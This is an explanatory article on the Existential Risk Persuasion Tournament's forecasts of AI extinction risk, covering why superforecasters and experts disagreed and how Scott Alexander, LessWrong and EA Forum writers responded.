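Most of the disagreement would remain if AGI arrived. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when told to assume AGI, but the experts raised theirs too, so the gap in percentage points grew even though the ratio shrank. Even if the experts had stayed at 2%, the superforecasters' increase would have closed less than half of the gap.

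These answers have two problems. The conditional questions asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, and 1% and 6% are also the two groups' medians for extinction from all causes. Some of the increase may therefore come from the wording. On the other hand, "by 2070" includes AGI that arrives as late as 2069. Superforecasters might have given a higher number if FRI had asked about AGI arriving around 2030, which would leave 70 years for something to go wrong before 2100.

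One question that resolves in 2030 may help a little in judging which group to trust. FRI asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligent AI, would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Does predicting other people's views show good judgment?

The XPT's designers hoped that intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other participants' estimates, would identify the people to trust on long-run questions. The participants who were best at it gave lower estimates of risk from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all experts.

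If people who are good at predicting what others think are also good at predicting events, this favours the lower estimates of extinction risk. Some evidence supports such a link, but only on short-run questions.

The score could also measure how well people know the group and how close they are to its average opinion. Superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community, and many have discussed forecasts together for years. People with unusual opinions also tend to overestimate how many others share them, as the most worried participants did in the XPT. A person who was right about a danger nobody else had noticed could easily get a poor score.

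The 2025 results make the conformity explanation more plausible. If lower risk estimates were a sign of better overall judgment, the people who did best on the 38 resolved questions should have given lower estimates, but they didn't.

### Can people forecast such small probabilities at all?

Both groups may have trouble putting numbers on these risks. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply, both for AI and in general, when FRI showed people examples of rare events. For human extinction in general, the median answer was 5% when FRI asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds and gave examples.

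An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the new format to have a weaker effect in the tournament, partly because most experts already had considered views. One reader replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If, hypothetically, the format had lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, both groups would still have been affected far less than the public. Yet their estimates of AI extinction risk would have been 0.00038% and 0.0003%, almost eliminating the gap between them.

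The background material may also have influenced the estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts started at 6% and finished at 3%. One participant who put the risk at 22% suspected that others had treated the 10% in Ord's book as the pessimist's answer and hadn't wanted to go above it.

### Deciding without choosing a side

Karger told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that people shouldn't assume the true risk lies between the two groups' estimates. It may be below both if people can't distinguish one in a million from 1%, or above both if the world is changing in ways that neither group understands.

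He advised testing a decision against each group's estimate. If the answer is the same either way, there's no need to choose between the groups. If it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident. Karger gave the example of economist Matt Clancy's study of whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of new technology. The results depended heavily on whose forecasts Clancy used.

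When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. They differed when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything on the risks yet. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in that scenario.

In an invented example of the test, a government will pay up to $1 million for each expected death it prevents. A $10 billion programme would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, that costs about $3,300 per death prevented on the superforecasters' estimate and about $420 on the experts', so the government should pay in either case. Stopping advanced AI altogether would remove the whole risk but cost $100 trillion, or about $3.3 million per death prevented on the superforecasters' estimate and $420,000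 on the experts'. The government should then pay only if it trusts the experts. But the test can fail if both estimates are far too high. If the true risk were one in 30 million, the public's answer for AI when FRI gave them rare events for comparison, even the $10 billion programme would cost about $375 million per death prevented.

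## How did Scott Alexander and other rationalist and effective altruist writers respond?

The XPT's results were awkward for rationalists, who gather on LessWrong and try to reason more accurately, and for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Both communities had promoted forecasting for years, and many of their members thought AI might well kill everyone. When forecasters with excellent records put the chance at 0.38%, those members had to lower their own estimates, trust the forecasters less, or explain why they were doing neither.

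### Scott Alexander's dilemma

Alexander wrote about the results in July 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which both rationalists and effective altruists read. The superforecasters and experts were supposed to converge on good forecasts, but Alexander wrote that "they didn't." The essay also came out as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

Four months earlier he had put his own estimate of AI doom at around 33%, which is 11 times the XPT experts' median and almost 90 times the superforecasters'. He wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat". He thought outsiders could sometimes disagree with experts, for instance when the experts had bad incentives or didn't understand statistics and prediction. But the XPT had paid people for good forecasts and included some of the best forecasters in the world, so neither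 excuse seemed to be available. (The first was stronger than it looked, because nobody earned anything for stating their true beliefs about 2100.)

Alexander's readers argued about what sort of expert this was. Airline pilots land tens of millions of flights a year, and everyone can see whether they succeed. One reader thought stock-pickers were a better comparison, since they know far more about the market than the public does and still don't beat it. Another suggested a third response, to conclude that nobody can predict this kind of event and stop assigning it a probability.

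Alexander distinguished two senses of updating. Updating on the inside view means checking whether the "mysterious lobe" of your brain that handles such questions now gives a different answer. Updating on the outside view means deciding how much to trust a group like this and shifting your estimate toward theirs by that much, whatever your intuition says.

The outside view sounds more disciplined, but it leaves open how to combine different forecasts. If someone who puts the risk at 33% gives the superforecasters' 0.38% equal weight, a simple average of the two probabilities is about 17%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives about 4%.

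One compromise he suggested was to act on the outside view, as a good citizen, while keeping the inside-view estimate. This stops people from counting the same opinions twice. For example, if three friends put a risk at 1%, 1% and 30%, their average is 10.7%. If the third friend adopts that average, the group's new average is 4.2%, and if the friend then adopts 4.2%, it falls to 2.1%. The worried friend's opinion almost disappears, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

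The compromise works best for someone who can keep the two numbers separate. Keeping them separate is harder for a writer with a large audience, because publishing an estimate is also a way of acting on it.

### Had the participants understood the argument?

Alexander resisted the result mainly because many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought even a smart person probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. He also found it harder to defer to people once he saw them making "the same dumb arguments" he was used to dismissing.

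Some participants told Alexander he was wrong about this. One, who had a doctorate in machine learning and had taken part as a superforecaster, thought he underestimated how slowly society adopts technology. This participant also argued that an AI would need machines to maintain its power plants before it killed everyone, and that it might have to deal with rival AIs. Another participant said it was the worried camp that had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. A third reader thought the case for AI extinction was simple enough for a ten-year-old to follow, and that people who had heard it just didn't find it plausible.

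Alexander's complaint is a reason to give the XPT less weight, but it's less convincing after FRI's 2023 follow-up, in which the sceptics focused on AI and still barely changed their forecasts.

Alexander returned to the problem of unscorable questions in 2024, in a post excerpted on an archive page called *Forecasting Research Institute*. A client had asked a group of superforecasters where COVID-19 came from. They put the chance of a natural origin at 73%, lowered it to 67% after the client sent them questions and articles, and then drifted most of the way back. Alexander saw this as an early large-scale attempt to find good reasoners through forecasting and then give them messier problems. He couldn't say how well it had worked, because nobody could check the answer.

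### Should everyone have lowered their estimates?

One reader on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, thought everyone should revise their views on AI because Tetlock had shown that superforecasters predict better than domain experts. The comparison of superforecasters with intelligence analysts doesn't support a claim that strong.

A superforecaster who wrote there about the follow-up study made a better argument. Most long, complicated arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, and if yours can't persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records, it's probably wrong too. This assumes only that superforecasters are reasonable judges of an argument, not that they are good at predicting the year 2100.

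Other readers wouldn't change their estimates much until someone explained why superforecasters and experts disagreed. One participant, who had put the risk of AI extinction at 22% during the tournament, said the results hardly mattered to them and that their estimate was now in the 30s. McCluskey, the participant who had complained about the lack of machine learning expertise, didn't know how much to change his estimate. He thought the growing alarm among leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio was stronger evidence.

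At least one reader of Alexander's blog took the tournament as a reason to worry more. This reader had thought human-level AI was possible but unlikely, and was surprised that 87% of the experts expected it by 2100.

The LessWrong dialogue *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* discussed in more depth whether a short-run forecasting record should count. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) One of the two writers argued that good short-run forecasters will predictably underestimate rare shocks, because ignoring such shocks usually improves their scores.

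Suppose a forecaster gives 0% to 20 unrelated events that each have a 2% chance. There is a 67% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster gets a better Brier score than a rival who correctly said 2% every time. Over hundreds of questions, rounding down to 0% would probably hurt the forecaster's score, but it could help them get selected on a shorter record.

The other writer accepted that this was a reason to defer somewhat less to superforecasters, but argued that ignoring them altogether would make sense only if practice at forecasting made people worse at long-range questions, which seemed implausible. That reply is sound, but it compares superforecasters with untrained people, so it doesn't show that they are better than AI experts.

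They also disagreed about whether anyone can justify a number as low as 0.4%. The doubter thought estimates between 0.1% and 1% were close to the limit of how far people can trust their own reasoning. For example, suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of having badly misjudged the whole subject, and that the risk would be 10% in that case. That possibility alone contributes 0.5%, more than the superforecasters' entire estimate. But the same argument would give a sizeable probability to almost any frightening story, including alien invasion, so anyone making it needs an independent reason to take AI more seriously than aliens.

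### Other good forecasters gave higher numbers

Several readers objected to the idea that "the forecasters" thought the risk was low. Their main example was Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with an excellent record. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, the team's members together gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. One reader thought the team's record was clearly better than the typical superforecaster's, especially on AI.

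Samotsvety's 25% is for an AI takeover, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction, and an AI could take over and leave billions of people alive. But that can't easily explain the whole gap, because both numbers could be right only if about one takeover in 66 ended in extinction. The XPT experts' 3% is easier to reconcile with Samotsvety's number, since about one takeover in eight would have to end in extinction.

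The samples also differed. Samotsvety is a handful of people who chose to work together, while the XPT had 88 superforecasters answering its AI questions. A forum reader speculated that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on AI and knew more about the technology. When another reader mentioned knowing many excellent forecasters with high estimates, someone questioned whether that sample was better than Tetlock's. The objection was fair, since people tend to know forecasters who share their interests.

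A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue preferred to compare safety researchers with Metaculus, a public forecasting site that also has a strong record on AI. The commenter thought its users expected powerful AI sooner than superforecasters did and saw more danger in it. But the commenter admitted that the site's forecasts were inconsistent, and the forecast on its main question about human extinction by 2100 was only 1%.

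These examples show that skilled forecasters can reach estimates other than 0.38%. They're weaker evidence that the true risk is higher, because readers looked for them after seeing a result that surprised them.

### Who gains from a high estimate?

Some readers had a less charitable explanation for the gap. One wrote that AI safety workers had a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger. Another replied that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers. The first reader answered that safety researchers' jobs still depended on the risk being high.

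A third pointed out that the argument also works in reverse, because AI developers profit when people think their products are safe. One could make the same charge against experts on nuclear war or climate change, whether or not those risks are real.

This is a good reason not to treat motive as evidence about AI itself. But the two charges aren't equally relevant to the XPT. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. So some of the experts had careers tied to the subject. The superforecasters were mostly not AI developers, so the developers' profits can't explain their low estimates.

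The superforecaster who defended deferring to the group argued that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%, while safety researchers would have to give up the belief that they might be among the most important people in history. That's probably true of some researchers, but superforecasters are known for seeing through hype and may also find it embarrassing to endorse a doomsday prediction.

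Career choice could produce the gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates even if everyone were honest. People who think AI is likely to be dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers. One reader added that forecasters who came to the same conclusion might already have left forecasting to work on safety. A gap produced this way would not show which group had judged the evidence correctly.

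### Did people doubt the method because they disliked the answer?

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger for the podcast by Rodriguez and Harris, was unusually frank in admitting that she became more inclined to trust the experts because the superforecasters' estimates were so low. If a group earns our trust through its record, it seems wrong to withdraw that trust when it disagrees with us.

Yet a surprising answer can be a legitimate reason to doubt its source. For example, a reader might be 80% sure that superforecasters can judge AI risk well, and think there is a 10% chance they would give such a low estimate if they can and a 50% chance if they can't. After seeing the estimate, the reader should be only 44% sure that they can. But the reader should also lower their own estimate of the risk, because the superforecasters may still be right. A reader who trusts the forecasters less but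 doesn't change their own estimate at all is probably using the doubt to protect a belief.

Readers on both sides pointed to flaws that supported their own views. Worried readers complained that some of the superforecasters didn't deserve the title, while less worried readers suspected that the expert sample contained too many effective altruists. One sceptic of existential risk who had dropped out said that being asked about extinction in some 60 different ways felt "a bit like a push poll".

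But some of the criticism wasn't an excuse, since people had questioned the claim that superforecasters outperform experts before any XPT results came out. Worried readers also didn't necessarily want to be right. One told Alexander that the study had given them "a glimmer of hope", and that it was "extremely disheartening" to learn how little some participants knew about AI risk.

In 2024, Alexander quoted a reader who thought it very unlikely that the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk had changed how effective altruists spent their money. If so, that wouldn't necessarily mean effective altruists were acting in bad faith. As the superforecaster on the EA Forum pointed out, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had argued for work on AI risk using a probability of only one in 1,000. The superforecasters' median was almost four times as high.
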